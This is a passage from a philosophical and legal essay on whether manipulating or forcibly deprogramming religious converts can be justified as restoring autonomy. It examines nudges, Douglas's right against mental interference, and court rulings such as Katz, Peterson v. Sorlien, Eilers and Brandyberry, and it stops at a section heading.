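The argument also depends on what would have happened without the campaign. People sometimes learn from their mistakes on their own. Counter-manipulation might start them thinking sooner, hinder thinking they had already begun, or make no difference, and Wilkinson doubts that anyone knows which. The argument has a problem if the smoker would have recovered his autonomy unaided, because the choice is then between temporary manipulation followed by freedom and a new manipulation that may last longer.

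Eileen Barker's figures on turnover suggest that many converts leave unaided. The parents of a recent recruit should therefore not assume that she will stay under the group's influence unless they counter it with their own. They would have a better case for counter-manipulation if she had been a member for ten years and showed no sign of leaving, although by then she would have more friends, habits and beliefs tied to the group.

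Finally, the good that breaks the tie has to be real. Wilkinson admits that health isn't always the most important value. The pleasure and cheapness of junk food might outweigh the benefit of eating vegetables, and smokers who die early may save more in pensions than they cost in medical care. But he still thinks health is valuable enough that manipulation in its favour would often lead to a better result.

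*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious even about this. An outsider who manipulates someone takes over a choice about that person's life, and may know less about that life than the person does. A health agency, for example, knows a lot about how smoking affects the lungs but very little about what a particular smoker enjoys.

This condition is much harder to meet in Ruth's case. Most smokers agree that health is good, even if they care more about other things, but Ruth doesn't agree that leaving her church would be good for her. Her family can't settle that disagreement by assuming that it would. They could appeal to something she also values, such as medical care she has been neglecting, but that would at most justify manipulating her into seeing a doctor, which she could do without leaving the church.

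A more basic problem with using this defence for deprogramming is that substitution leaves the person as manipulated as before. It restores nothing, so anyone who relies on it has given up premise 3. The case for substitution is paternalist, since the smoker's autonomy is the same either way and only the benefit to the smoker's health supports it. The earlier manipulation gives the paternalist the excuse that he takes away no independence the smoker still had. A deprogrammer could try to use that excuse, but he would need de-manipulation to claim that he had given the convert back her own mind.

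### Misuse, trust and roles

A campaign may meet all these conditions for one smoker but not for another. A broadcast advertisement reaches people who had ignored the tobacco companies and people who took up smoking knowing the risks. If the wilting cigarette frightens them, the campaign is manipulating them for the first time, like the women in the screening example. A family has only one person to consider, but it can still be wrong about whether anyone is manipulating her.

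Wilkinson recognises that counter-manipulation might be misapplied. He also worries that it might undermine trust, break the norms of certain roles and encourage a regrettable social practice. He expects these objections to be decisive in some cases but not all.

If smokers find out that a health agency exaggerated the risk of impotence, they may not believe its next warning, which could be about an epidemic. Ruth's family could lose even more, because a church that portrays hostile relatives as agents of Satan can point to her brother's lie as proof. Ruth may then not come if her mother later does fall ill.

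The worry about roles is that people expect different things from an official, a salesman and a brother. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary between relationships (as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A brother can probably nag and sulk in ways that would be unprofessional in a counsellor. But the lie Ruth's brother told about their mother may be a worse betrayal than the same lie from a stranger, because she had good reason to rely on him.

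Wilkinson also asks how two wrongs can make a right. If manipulating people is wrong because it is bad for them, counter-manipulation that meets his conditions seems acceptable, since the smoker loses no autonomy and gains health. But manipulation may be wrong because it fails to respect people, in which case the agency fails to respect the smoker just as the tobacco company did. Wilkinson says he is drawn to this objection, but replies that the gain in health might override the wrong, provided that the person is left no less autonomous.

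That reply is reasonable but fairly weak. Philosophers distinguish between an act that isn't wrong at all in the circumstances and one that is wrong to some extent but justified on balance. Misdirection in a football match isn't wrong at all, since the players expect it. If the health agency's manipulation is only justified on balance, the agency has a continuing reason to look for an honest alternative and to switch to it when it finds one. Deprogrammers who thought they were simply undoing a wrong felt no need to look for an alternative.

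### A shelf and a spray

Defenders of nudges use a similar argument. A nudge steers people's choices by changing their surroundings, and relies on quick, low-effort habits such as choosing whatever is most noticeable. In the standard example, a university cafeteria puts its healthiest dishes at eye level. Something has to be at eye level, so defenders argue that the cafeteria has only replaced one influence with another.

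In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas states the principle behind this reasoning, which is that an intervention doesn't wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have been present anyway. He counts two influences as different in kind only if the new one is morally more problematic than the old. Having Jill stock a shelf instead of Jack, for example, isn't a difference in kind.

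Douglas then imagines a cafeteria that uses a drug instead. The drug is safe, and people who inhale it feel a mild desire for flavours mostly found in vegetables. The staff spray it from a sprinkler system. The spray is visible, and it is widely known that some cafeterias do this, but the staff don't draw attention to it and most customers never consider the possibility. Some of them choose healthier food because of the drug. Many philosophers would say the staff have wronged these customers, even if the vegetables do them good.

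Yet chemicals already influence everyone's appetite. The hormone angiotensin II affects thirst, and very low blood sugar makes people extremely hungry and impatient. So the staff have merely replaced some chemical influences with others. The new ones are deliberate and favour different foods, but the same is true of the rearranged shelf. Douglas argues that if merely replacing one influence with another excuses the shelf, it also excuses the spray.

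Douglas considers two ways of resisting this conclusion. The first is that desires produced by a drug would be stronger or feel different. But the drug could be very mild, and moving food around also slightly changes the strength and feel of people's desires. The second, which he takes more seriously, is that the spray acts directly on the body and so infringes the right to bodily integrity. But that right is usually thought to rest on a deeper right to govern oneself, which critics say nudges infringe too. Defenders reply that nudges are acceptable because people know such methods exist, can easily avoid them and aren't tricked by having their irrationality exploited. The spray could meet all three requirements, for instance if customers could ask the staff about it and eat elsewhere, and it would still seem wrong.

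Douglas thinks the defender of nudges has four possible stances, each involving a significant concession. She can accept that the spray wrongs nobody. She can concede that some ordinary nudges do wrong people, perhaps whenever they replace accidental influences with deliberate ones. She can look for a morally relevant difference between the cases, most promisingly in the spray's direct effect on the body. Or she can insist that there is a difference without explaining it, because most people share her intuition.

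Conceding that some nudges do wrong people seems the most sensible of these. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this. A man on his way to a job interview is in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Somebody was going to bump the rival anyway, but that doesn't excuse bumping him on purpose.

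This objection is weaker against Wilkinson's argument than against the defence of nudges. Tobacco advertisers influence smokers deliberately, so a health agency that counters them isn't replacing accidental influence with deliberate control. Wilkinson also concludes only that counter-manipulation can be defensible, and it could be defensible and still wrong someone.

But the spray example can be adapted to Wilkinson's argument. Suppose a snack company has secretly been releasing a drug that makes customers crave crisps, and the cafeteria staff respond with an equal dose of the vegetable drug. If the staff could open a window or put up a warning sign instead, they should. If they could do neither, Wilkinson's other conditions might all hold. The spray then seems less bad than before, but it is hard to believe that the customers would have no complaint against the staff. If they do have one,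 the staff have still wronged them, although the snack company's earlier wrong may help to justify the spray.

### A right against interference with the mind

Douglas has since developed an account of what such a complaint might be. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), he argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, much like their right against interference with their bodies. It protects them from actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change. Drugging someone without consent is the clearest violation. Subliminal images can also violate the right, as can loot boxes, the chance-based rewards in computer games that condition players to keep playing. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), he argued for the right by appealing to cases that seem wrong and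 claiming that five other explanations don't fully account for the wrongness. The book adds an argument from self-ownership, that people who own themselves also own their minds.

If this right exists, a recruiter who violates it doesn't remove it. A burglar who rearranges your furniture doesn't give your neighbour permission to break in and put it back where he thinks it belongs. A relative who used conditioning or subliminal images to undo a conversion would therefore wrong the convert a second time. Douglas uses "wrong" in a limited sense, so the relative might still be justified on balance, but the more serious the interference, the stronger the justification he would need.

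How serious an interference is may depend on what it changes. Very small effects presumably don't count. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes Douglas and Forsberg's comparison of such effects to waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver. Changing an important mental state may be much more serious. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a post about the book, Douglas explains that a belief can be important because many other beliefs depend on it, as with his belief in the scientific method. An attachment to a friend who died long ago can be important just because the person regards it as important.

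A convert's faith usually shapes most of what she does and is part of how she sees herself. Changing it by manipulation would therefore be a much larger interference than changing a smoker's taste for cigarettes. If the recruiters instilled the faith by manipulation, their wrong was correspondingly serious, but the faith is no less important to her now, when somebody else proposes to remove it.

Douglas is unsure how to count indirect effects. Suppose someone slips a mood-boosting drug into a gloomy friend's coffee, and the friend cheers up and develops a passion for model trains. Douglas asks whether the size of the interference depends only on how important the gloom was, or also on how important the new passion is. The same question arises when a family manipulates a convert's homesickness. They directly change only a passing feeling, but they hope this will change her faith too.

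The right Douglas defends doesn't cover every kind of manipulation. Ruth's brother lied to her, but her decision to come home was still responsive to reasons as she understood them, because a sick mother is a good reason to come home. He may have wronged her by lying without interfering with her mind in Douglas's sense. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broader right to form one's attitudes in light of reasons, which protects against all nonrational interventions. That right would count against the wilting cigarette as well as the cowboy, at least where they work by association. On either account, the brother may tell Ruth the truth, even if it upsets her.

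### When the person has already decided to leave

Counter-manipulation seems easiest to accept when it serves a goal the person already has. Massimo Renzo objects even to this in "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He argues that a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act for reasons and makes it serve the manipulator's own ends. This applies even when the manipulator gets you to reach your own goal. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes. The manipulator's end is that you reach the goal, and he has not treated you as free to decide whether to pursue it and how.

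The encyclopedia's 2026 revision describes a case that tests this view. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, perhaps exaggerating how disappointed her friends would be. He seems to be supporting her autonomy more than undermining it, and his action is plausibly not wrong on balance. Even so, a non-manipulative way of helping her would have been better.

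That last judgment is awkward for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. They can deny that Irving did anything wrong, or say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy briefly but increased it overall. Renzo has a simpler explanation, that Irving took it upon himself to make sure Tonya kept to her decision. Renzo's objection would be much weaker if Tonya had asked for this in advance. If she had told Irving to say whatever it took to stop her going back, he would be pursuing an end she had given him, by means she had accepted.

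Even without such a request, her earlier decision matters. She concluded after living with the man that she was better off alone, so Irving doesn't have to rely on his own opinion. Her decision also sets a baseline that Irving didn't choose, since he is trying to keep her to her own plan and has helped her if she carries it out. If she had never decided to leave, he would only be replacing her judgment of the relationship with his.

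Tonya's decision doesn't bind her forever, though, so Irving's excuse for manipulating her is much stronger during a bad weekend than over the following year. People reconsider for good reasons as well as bad ones, and he may not be able to tell which kind she has. If she thinks it over calmly for several months and concludes that she wants to go back, he can no longer claim to be acting on her judgment. He can still argue with her or offer her a place to stay.

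Most converts never made a decision like Tonya's. At 21, Ruth had no view about whether to leave a church after two years in it. Her family may be confident that she would decide to leave if she could think clearly, but that is a prediction, whereas Irving relies on a decision Tonya actually made. Linda Epstein's signed request to be removed if she ever went back looks more like a prior decision, but she signed it during her deprogramming, so it can't be treated as a decision made freely.

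A few converts are in Tonya's position for a while. David Molko twice asked to leave the farm at Boonville before he knew whose it was. A friend who tricked him onto a bus home then would have had an excuse much like Irving's. By the time deprogrammers seized him, he had learned the church's name and stayed, so they could not rely on his earlier wish to leave, which was long out of date.

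## Whether restoring autonomy justifies force, and how courts answered

A convert whose brother tricks her into coming to dinner can leave once she discovers the trick, unlike one held behind a locked door. Premise 4 therefore has to justify much more in a forcible deprogramming, including the loss of liberty, the fear of being seized, and days of argument with people who won't let her leave. Premise 5 also matters more, since a captive can do little to correct a captor's mistake.

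American families and deprogrammers tried three ways of making such confinement lawful. Some asked a court beforehand for legal control of the convert. Some argued afterwards that the convert had come to agree to it. Others admitted doing what would normally be a crime but argued that it had prevented something worse.

### Asking a court beforehand

Guardianship is the most respectable of these routes because a family that goes to a judge accepts that it isn't entitled to decide alone. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977). The parents of five adult members of the Unification Church asked a San Francisco judge to make them temporary conservators, or guardians with power over where their children lived, for thirty days. Their lawyer described the plan as "reality-inducing therapy", consisting of food, sleep, books on coercive persuasion and talks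 with former members. California then allowed a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons", wording that came from an 1891 law meant mainly to protect property.

The hearing lasted more than two weeks. The parents' psychiatrist, who had interviewed the members for about an hour and a quarter, found them wide-eyed, childlike and ignorant of current events. He conceded that one of them, Barbara Underwood, had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychologist for the parents thought the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war. The members' experts tested them and found them healthy. The judge granted the parents' request without making findings of fact. He said he "could see the love here of a parent for his child" and didn't need to go further. That reasoning would let almost any loving parent take control of an adult child.

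The Court of Appeal set the orders aside. It held that the phrase about artful and designing persons was "too vague to be applied in the world of ideas". A judge can work out whether a swindler has cost someone money, but has no similar way to tell whether a preacher has deceived someone about God. The court also held that nobody could take control of an adult unless the adult was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food, clothing and shelter. If brainwashing had made the members ill, their parents had to use the state's mental health procedures, which protected patients, because to do less "is to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

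The court's remaining reason was freedom of religion. It thought that a judge who asks whether faith or coercive persuasion changed a convert's life is already questioning the faith. This reason is less convincing than the other two, because a judge can find out whether a group lied to recruits or kept them awake without deciding whether its doctrine is true. The Supreme Court of California relied on a similar distinction when it let David Molko and Tracy Leal sue over their recruitment.

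The appeal court said that reasonable people could differ about the theory of mind control, and that the parents' evidence, if believed, would support a finding of coercive persuasion. The parents still lost, because being under someone's influence is different from being unable to look after oneself.

The ruling came too late for three of the five members. In late March 1977 the court had temporarily forbidden the parents to use anyone to change their children's beliefs. The members' lawyers soon complained that the parents were disobeying, and the parents replied that two of the members had asked for deprogramming. Underwood then dismissed her lawyers and consented to a conservatorship, and the lawyers could not find out whether she had done so freely. Two others did the same, so the final decision covered only John Hovard and Jan Kaplan. A temporary order can have permanent effects, because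 a person who changes her mind while it is in force may no longer want it overturned.

Governor Hugh Carey vetoed New York's guardianship bills in 1980 and 1981. The 1981 bill was more precise than the old California wording. It required a family to show that the group recruited by deception and also deprived members of food or sleep, isolated them from their families, or worked them unusually long hours. The family also had to show that the convert had changed suddenly and radically, could no longer look after his own welfare, and did not understand that he needed care. But much of the bill concerned the group's conduct and how much the convert had changed, and a judge can't tell from either whether the convert can make a decision now.

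A family could also use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, against the group. The parents of Wendy Helander, a Unification Church member, tried this in Washington, D.C., claiming the church held her by mind control. In 1975 the court heard psychiatrists on both sides and found too little evidence. According to LeMoult, a Connecticut court later compared Ted Patrick's methods to "a fictional television melodrama" and awarded Helander $5,000 against him for trying to deprogram her.

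Proposals for milder court orders have continued. One, published in 2017, would require a member to attend weekly meetings, including a two-hour session with a deprogrammer, but would leave him free to stay in the group afterwards. This interferes much less than thirty days in a parent's custody, and it accepts a considered decision to stay. But a judge would issue the first order without hearing from the member, who is best placed to say what is wrong with the family's account.

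### Agreement after the fact

The court decision that most fully accepted the corrective argument is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). Susan Jungclaus Peterson was a 21-year-old college student and a member of The Way, a ministry that raised money by selling taped courses. Her grades had fallen, and she had sold the car her father gave her. In May 1976 her father picked her up at the end of term and, instead of taking her home, drove her to a house in Minneapolis where a deprogrammer was waiting.

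Susan spent much of the first two days curled up on a bed with her fingers in her ears, crying. By the third day she was friendly. Over the next two weeks she roller-skated, played softball in a public park within sight of two policemen, and flew to Ohio, where an FBI agent asked whether she was safe. She didn't complain to anyone. On the sixteenth day her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, went outside, waved down a police car, and returned to her fiancé and The Way, and then she sued.

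The jury rejected her claim of false imprisonment but found two of the women involved liable for deliberately causing her emotional distress, and awarded $10,000 in punitive damages. On appeal, the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected the imprisonment claim for the last thirteen days on the ordinary ground that she could have left. That ground didn't cover the first three days, since her father admitted that she had not gone with him willingly.

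For those days, the majority relied on an argument very close to the corrective one. It reasoned that The Way's indoctrination might have impaired Susan's capacity to consent, that she regained it only after three days of deprogramming, and that her later conduct showed her agreement. It held that parents and their agents are not liable for limiting an adult child's movements if they believe her judgment is impaired and reasonably believe she is in a cult, and if she "at some juncture assents". The court added that it did not endorse self-help and that the Constitution required the least restrictive alternative.

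Justices Wahl and Otis each wrote a dissent. Wahl pointed out that the father had taken his daughter to a basement bedroom "kicking and screaming", and had later held her arms from behind for perhaps half an hour. Susan also testified that the deprogrammer threatened her with commitment to a state hospital. Wahl argued that, under settled law, a captor's good intentions are no defence to false imprisonment. The majority had cited a Rhode Island case in which Patrick successfully defended a similar claim, but the judge there had disbelieved the woman's account of being held by force. Otis objected that the majority gave no test for impaired judgment except that the person's zeal alarmed somebody, and that a captive might assent only because she "yields or surrenders, possibly from exhaustion or fatigue".

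The dissenters have the better argument, even if the majority was right about Susan's state of mind. If three days of deprogramming restored her capacity, she still had it on day sixteen, when she refused to sign the release and went back. With that capacity restored, she apparently judged that her parents had wronged her. The majority could reply that consent, once given, can't be withdrawn for days already past. But playing softball on day seven is only very indirect evidence that she forgave what happened on day one, and when her parents asked her directly, she refused.

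The rule also gives captors a bad incentive, because it may protect a family that holds a protesting daughter until she gives in, but not one that releases her after two days. It also makes the lawfulness of a seizure depend on the captive's later behaviour, which nobody can know at the time. The father had to decide on the first evening whether he was allowed to carry his daughter to the basement, without knowing how she would behave the following week.

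The ruling is fairly narrow, because the court had to read the evidence in favour of those who had won at trial, and it said that Susan's consent would have counted for less if a parent had not been involved. *Devotion, Damages and Deprogrammers* (1991) counts the case among those that accepted the brainwashing theory, but also lists courts that refused to allow claims based on it.

William Eilers's case soon tested the limits of the defence. In August 1982 Eilers, 24 and on crutches, was leaving a clinic in Winona, Minnesota, with his pregnant wife when relatives and hired deprogrammers seized them. The couple belonged to a small authoritarian group, the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ. Four men carried him to a room with boarded windows and handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days. After several days he pretended to cooperate. On the sixth day the team put him in a car to take him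 to Iowa for more deprogramming, and he jumped out and shouted for help. His wife stayed with the deprogrammers, left the group and later divorced him.

In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), heard in the federal district court in Minnesota, the deprogrammers argued that Eilers, like Susan Peterson, had agreed by the fourth day. The judge replied that many people in his position would feign consent out of fear or to get a chance to escape. Unlike Susan, Eilers had never been free to leave, so the judge ruled that the deprogrammers had falsely imprisoned him and left only the damages to a jury. This limit is sensible because a person's agreement is much weaker evidence of what she wants when she has no other way to leave.

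### The lesser evil

Deprogrammers facing criminal charges usually relied on necessity, also called the choice-of-evils defence, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. It is the legal version of premise 4. A court may, for example, excuse a driver who runs a red light to get a bleeding passenger to hospital. Deprogrammers argued that they abducted a convert to prevent the greater harm the group was doing to the convert's mind.

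The defence succeeded in some early trials. After the New York jury acquitted Patrick of seizing Daniel Voll, a federal judge in Seattle acquitted him in 1974 of kidnapping Kathy Crampton, a member of a local commune. The judge ruled that Patrick could act on her parents' reasonable belief that she was in imminent danger. In 1981, however, a California appeal court held that a deprogrammer must personally believe that the crime is necessary and must investigate whether the parents are right. The later rule is much better, because a hired deprogrammer who may rely on his client's belief has no reason to check it.

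In Colorado, a judge has to decide whether the alleged facts would amount to a justification before a jury may hear the choice-of-evils defence. In *People v. Patrick*, a 1975 Colorado appeal, Patrick couldn't use the defence because his lawyer had told the trial judge he didn't want such a ruling. The *Choice of evils* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes still included the requirement in 2024.

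Under *Eilers*, the defence requires the captor to reasonably believe that someone faces imminent physical injury. The captor may hold the person only long enough to hand them over to the proper authorities, and must use the least restrictive means of preventing the harm. Eilers's family feared suicide because he had written a letter describing demons telling him to kill himself. But three weeks before the abduction, a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him and told the family that he showed no sign of being dangerous, and the deprogrammers knew this.

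The judge nevertheless assumed for the sake of argument that Eilers had been in danger, and still rejected the defence. The captors had five business days in which to call the police, ask for a psychiatric examination or start commitment proceedings. Instead they hid him from the police, who were searching for him. The judge pointed out that Richard Delgado, whose work deprogrammers liked to cite, had wanted force used only after a court found that the convert was under mind control. Delgado also thought that milder measures, including time in a neutral place, should come first and that the convert should have a lawyer and a hearing, but Eilers got none of these safeguards.

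In May 1987, associates of Robert Brandyberry, one of the deprogrammers Eilers sued, seized Christina Adolfsson, a 29-year-old Swedish member of the Unification Church, from a street in Denver. They moved her from house to house for several days before she escaped in Kansas. At their trial, Brandyberry and Dennis Whelan made the corrective argument in almost its pure form, claiming that the injury they sought to prevent was the destruction of her ability to think and act freely. They presented evidence about the church's recruiting, its fundraising and Moon's criminal record. The jury acquitted them.

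The prosecution appealed on a question of law, and in *People v. Brandyberry* (1990) the Colorado Court of Appeals disapproved of letting the jury hear the defence at all. The statute requires an emergency and an imminent injury. Adolfsson had been a member for more than six years and seemed physically and mentally healthy. Her captors mentioned the risk that she would take part in a mass wedding, but she had already taken part in a similar ceremony without obvious ill effects. They had not asked the police or a court for help or looked into guardianship. The appeal court also thought jurors had been invited to judge the church instead of the danger to her.

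The deprogrammers' best reply is that imminence is the wrong test for an injury that has already happened. If a man has kept a woman locked in his cellar for six years, a rescuer shouldn't have to show that she faces some new harm before breaking down the door. This is a fair objection to the wording of the defence. But the woman wants to come out, and a rescuer can find that out without locking her up again. Slow, continuous harm also leaves time to go to court, so the rescuer loses the usual excuse for acting alone.

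Judge Dubofsky, who agreed with the result, thought the defence might succeed in an extreme case, such as a religion that practised human sacrifice or physically restrained its members. A rescuer in such a case would be saving someone from violence or captivity, and would not need to show that anyone had manipulated that person's beliefs.

The facts in the Idaho Supreme Court's *State v. Howley* (1996) were even further from an emergency. Laverne Collins-Macchio, 39, had just put her four boys to bed in Boise in November 1991 when a man came to the door with a pizza she hadn't ordered. He pulled her outside, and two men forced her into a van while her children screamed. The abductors had cut off her telephone service. Her mother had hired the men, and her sister ran across the street to look after the boys. For most of the following week, lecturers in a hotel room attacked her religion, the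 Church Universal and Triumphant. She tried talking with them because they said it would make things go faster, then asked to leave, then ignored them. They released her the day before Thanksgiving without having changed her mind.

Her mother and sister said they feared she would take the children to the church's bomb shelter in Montana, which they believed held guns. The evidence was that she had talked of perhaps moving someday to Bozeman, 60 to 90 miles from the shelter. According to Nielsen, in *Cult Deprogramming Verdict*, the necessity defence succeeded in a first trial over the abduction. The Idaho Supreme Court then unanimously rejected it for Howley and three others, because they had shown no specific threat of immediate harm and nobody had first tried anything gentler. The four had agreed with the prosecution to plead guilty to felonies if they lost on the necessity defence and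 to misdemeanours if they won.

Juries were often more sympathetic than appeal judges. *Cults, Deprogrammers, and the Necessity Defense* (1981) proposes a distinction that may help explain this. In a true choice of evils, the defendant reasonably tries to prevent a greater harm, while in compulsion he reacts understandably to the pressure of circumstances. Jurors who acquit may think they would have been desperate too. That could be a good reason to punish a mother lightly, but it doesn't make what she did right, and it hardly applies to a professional deprogrammer she pays. The article concludes that either defence would rarely succeed in a deprogramming case.

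### Scott, Riera Blume and Goto

A civil case did the most to end forcible deprogramming in America. In January 1991, associates of the deprogrammer Rick Ross seized Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church near Seattle, at his mother's request. They handcuffed him, gagged him with duct tape and took him to a beach house with straps across the windows. After four days of argument, he faked tears and remorse. The deprogrammers took him out to dinner to celebrate, and he ran from the restaurant and called the police.

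A criminal jury acquitted Ross in 1993, apparently because the prosecution hadn't proved that he took part in restraining Scott. In September 1995 a civil jury found that Ross, two associates and the Cult Awareness Network had conspired to violate Scott's civil rights. It awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.5 million against Ross, $1 million against the network and $250,000 against each associate. The network was liable because one of its volunteers had referred Scott's mother to Ross. The network went bankrupt in 1996, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against it by two votes to one in 1998.

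Scott's lawyer was a prominent Scientologist, and Scientologists bought the bankrupt network's name and telephone number. Scott later reconciled with his mother, changed lawyers and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. Some of the network's defenders see this as a sign that Scientology had used Scott, and Scientology may have had its own reasons for supporting the suit. The settlement doesn't change what happened at the beach house, and Scott's new lawyer warned against reading it as a vindication of Ross.

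In June 1984, police in Barcelona detained members of an esoteric group during a criminal investigation. A judge ordered their release but suggested that they go to their families and voluntarily enter a psychiatric centre. Catalan police instead drove six of them to a hotel, where their families and an anti-sect association held them for ten days for deprogramming. Spanish courts acquitted the officials involved and considered their motives well-meaning. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that Spain had violated the six members' right to liberty. The court found that the detention had no basis in law and, although the families and the association had guarded the members, could not have happened without the authorities' help. It saw no need to rule separately on freedom of religion.

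Toru Goto's confinement in Japan was the longest. His family held him in a series of apartments from September 1995 until February 2008, more than twelve years, to make him give up the Unification Church. He was badly malnourished when they put him out. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, so he sued. In 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered his relatives to pay about 22 million yen, with a deprogrammer and a pastor who had helped them liable for part of it. Japan's Supreme Court let the judgment stand in 2015. Under the corrective argument, his family could have taken his refusal to recant after ten years as a sign of how deep the control went, so they would never have had to conclude that they were wrong.

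Japanese authorities later acted against the church itself. In March 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered the Unification Church dissolved as a religious corporation because of the harm done by its fundraising. Such an order removes the church's legal status and tax privileges, but its members remain free to believe and meet.

### Langone's conditions

Courts judge whether a deprogramming is lawful, which is not quite the same as whether it is ethical. Michael Langone, the psychologist who surveyed parents about deprogramming, and his colleague Paul Martin addressed the ethical question in 1993. They did not endorse involuntary deprogramming, but thought it might be defensible in a few cases.

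They thought deprogramming was most plausibly justified when a group was keeping minor children from their parents. For an adult, they thought a reasonable likelihood of imminent danger to life was probably critical. Even that might not be enough, since the family could perhaps get a court order to remove the person. They considered deprogramming more defensible as the danger grows and as gentler measures become less likely to work.

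They also asked parents to act mainly for the convert's welfare and not just to relieve their own distress, to consult experts, including lawyers, and to check the deprogrammer's competence. Parents should make an informed decision themselves before asking the convert to make one. They should also be ready to defend their decision in court, where they might have to prove that the deprogramming was necessary and not merely that the group was harmful.

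These conditions would have ruled out most of the deprogrammings described above. They also make danger to life the justification for force, so loss of autonomy is no longer enough and premise 4 no longer holds in its original form. The main weakness is that the family still decides whether the conditions are met. Langone and Martin accepted that parents who reasonably believed there was no time for a court order could be ethically justified even if a judge later disagreed. That is probably right in a real emergency, but Eilers's relatives also believed he might kill himself, after a professional had told them he wasn't dangerous.

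### Compelling addicts to accept treatment

In 2008 the bioethicist Arthur Caplan made the best-known modern argument for using force to restore autonomy. He argued that the state could briefly compel addicts to take treatment, such as naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Addicts can usually reason well enough to pass an ordinary test of competence, but Caplan held that their craving coerces them, so they aren't governing their own lives. He concluded that if a short course of medication can remove the compulsion, respect for autonomy is a reason to impose it. The argument has the same form as the deprogrammers', with addiction in place of mind control.

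Caplan compared this with rehabilitation after a severe injury. Patients who have just lost the use of their limbs often say they want to die and refuse treatment. Staff commonly keep treating them for a while, expecting them to feel differently once they learn what their new life is like, and many do.

The case of Dax Cowart complicates this comparison. A gas explosion in Texas in 1973 severely burned and blinded him. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop treatment, but they continued against his will for more than a year. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy to be alive, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong to force him. A person can therefore welcome the result of compulsion and still deny that anyone had the right to use it, a distinction the majority in Susan Peterson's case overlooked.

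Critics of Caplan dispute his account of addiction as well. Many addicts stop without treatment, and many cut down when the price rises or when they might lose a job or a child, which is hard to explain if craving compels them. The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue that an addict's desire for a drug is a strong appetite of a familiar kind, and that its strength alone doesn't show a loss of autonomy. Someone who can't resist a drug in front of him may still be able to decide, when it isn't there, whether to enter a clinic, and if he can, others should respect his decision.

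It is also unclear whether compulsory drug treatment works. Dan Werb and colleagues reviewed nine studies of it in 2016. Two found benefits, two found more reoffending, and the rest showed no clear effect. Most compulsory programmes differ from what Caplan had in mind, so the review doesn't refute him, but it gives little reason to be confident that his approach would work. Treatment can also lead to death, because people who stop using opioids lose tolerance and may die if they go back to their old dose after release.

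Even with these objections, Caplan's case is stronger than the deprogrammers'. Doctors can detect physical dependence without asking what the patient believes. Many addicts also hate their craving, like the unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's example, so treatment may serve a wish they already have. Treatment with naltrexone also involves no persuasion. When it wears off, the patient can reconsider his life and use the drug again if he chooses, whereas a deprogrammer usually counted a return to the group as a failure. But forcing a drug on someone to change his cravings interferes with both body and mind, so on Thomas Douglas's account it would need a strong justification even if it succeeded.

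### What makes a case for force stronger

Doctors who treat a man delirious with fever have a much better case for using force than any deprogrammer in these lawsuits. Comparing them shows which features matter in justifying force.

| Person held or treated | Incapacity shown apart from the belief or choice | Serious danger | Time limit | Neutral decision-maker | Gentler means tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
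| Delirious patient | Yes | Yes | Until he can decide | Doctors, whom a court can review | Usually none available |
| Addict under Caplan's proposal | Disputed | Often | A short course | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the case |
| The five California members | No | No | 30 days | A judge | Not shown |
| Susan Peterson | No | Not shown | None | No | Not shown |
| William Eilers | No | Assumed by the judge | A week, then more in Iowa | No | No |
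| Christina Adolfsson | No | Not imminent | None shown | No | Persuasion only |
| Laverne Collins-Macchio | No | Not immediate | The captors' choice | No | No |

None of the deprogrammers or parents had evidence of incapacity beyond the conversion and the changes that came with it. This weakens the other safeguards too. A neutral decision-maker is of limited use without evidence that doesn't depend on what the convert believes. The California members had a judge, but he had no usable test to apply and relied on his sympathy for the parents. A time limit protects the convert only if she is released at the end whatever she then believes. Eilers's captors had planned to hold him for a week, but they were about to start a second round when he jumped from the car.

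Danger alone doesn't justify overriding an adult who has the capacity to decide. A Jehovah's Witness who understands that she may die without a blood transfusion is entitled to refuse it, and her doctors may not treat her on the theory that her parents indoctrinated her. Danger does determine how long others may wait while they find out whether a person can decide. If she is unconscious and bleeding and nobody knows her wishes, they can't wait at all. If she is healthy and has belonged to a church for six years, they have plenty of time.

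When all these conditions hold, it makes little difference whether anyone manipulated the person. Suppose Ruth has diabetes and stops taking insulin because her church teaches that prayer will heal her. After two days she is vomiting and too confused to say where she is. Her sister may call an ambulance, and the doctors may treat her, just as they would if she had run out of insulin. The church's influence might be a reason to keep its leaders away from her bedside, or to prosecute them if they lied to her about the risk, but it isn't what entitles the doctors to act. When her head clears, they should tell her exactly what will happen if she stops again, and make sure she can talk to them without a church member or her parents in the room. If she understands and still wants to go back to the farm, they have to let her go.

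## The objection that anyone could use the argument to dismiss choices they dislike

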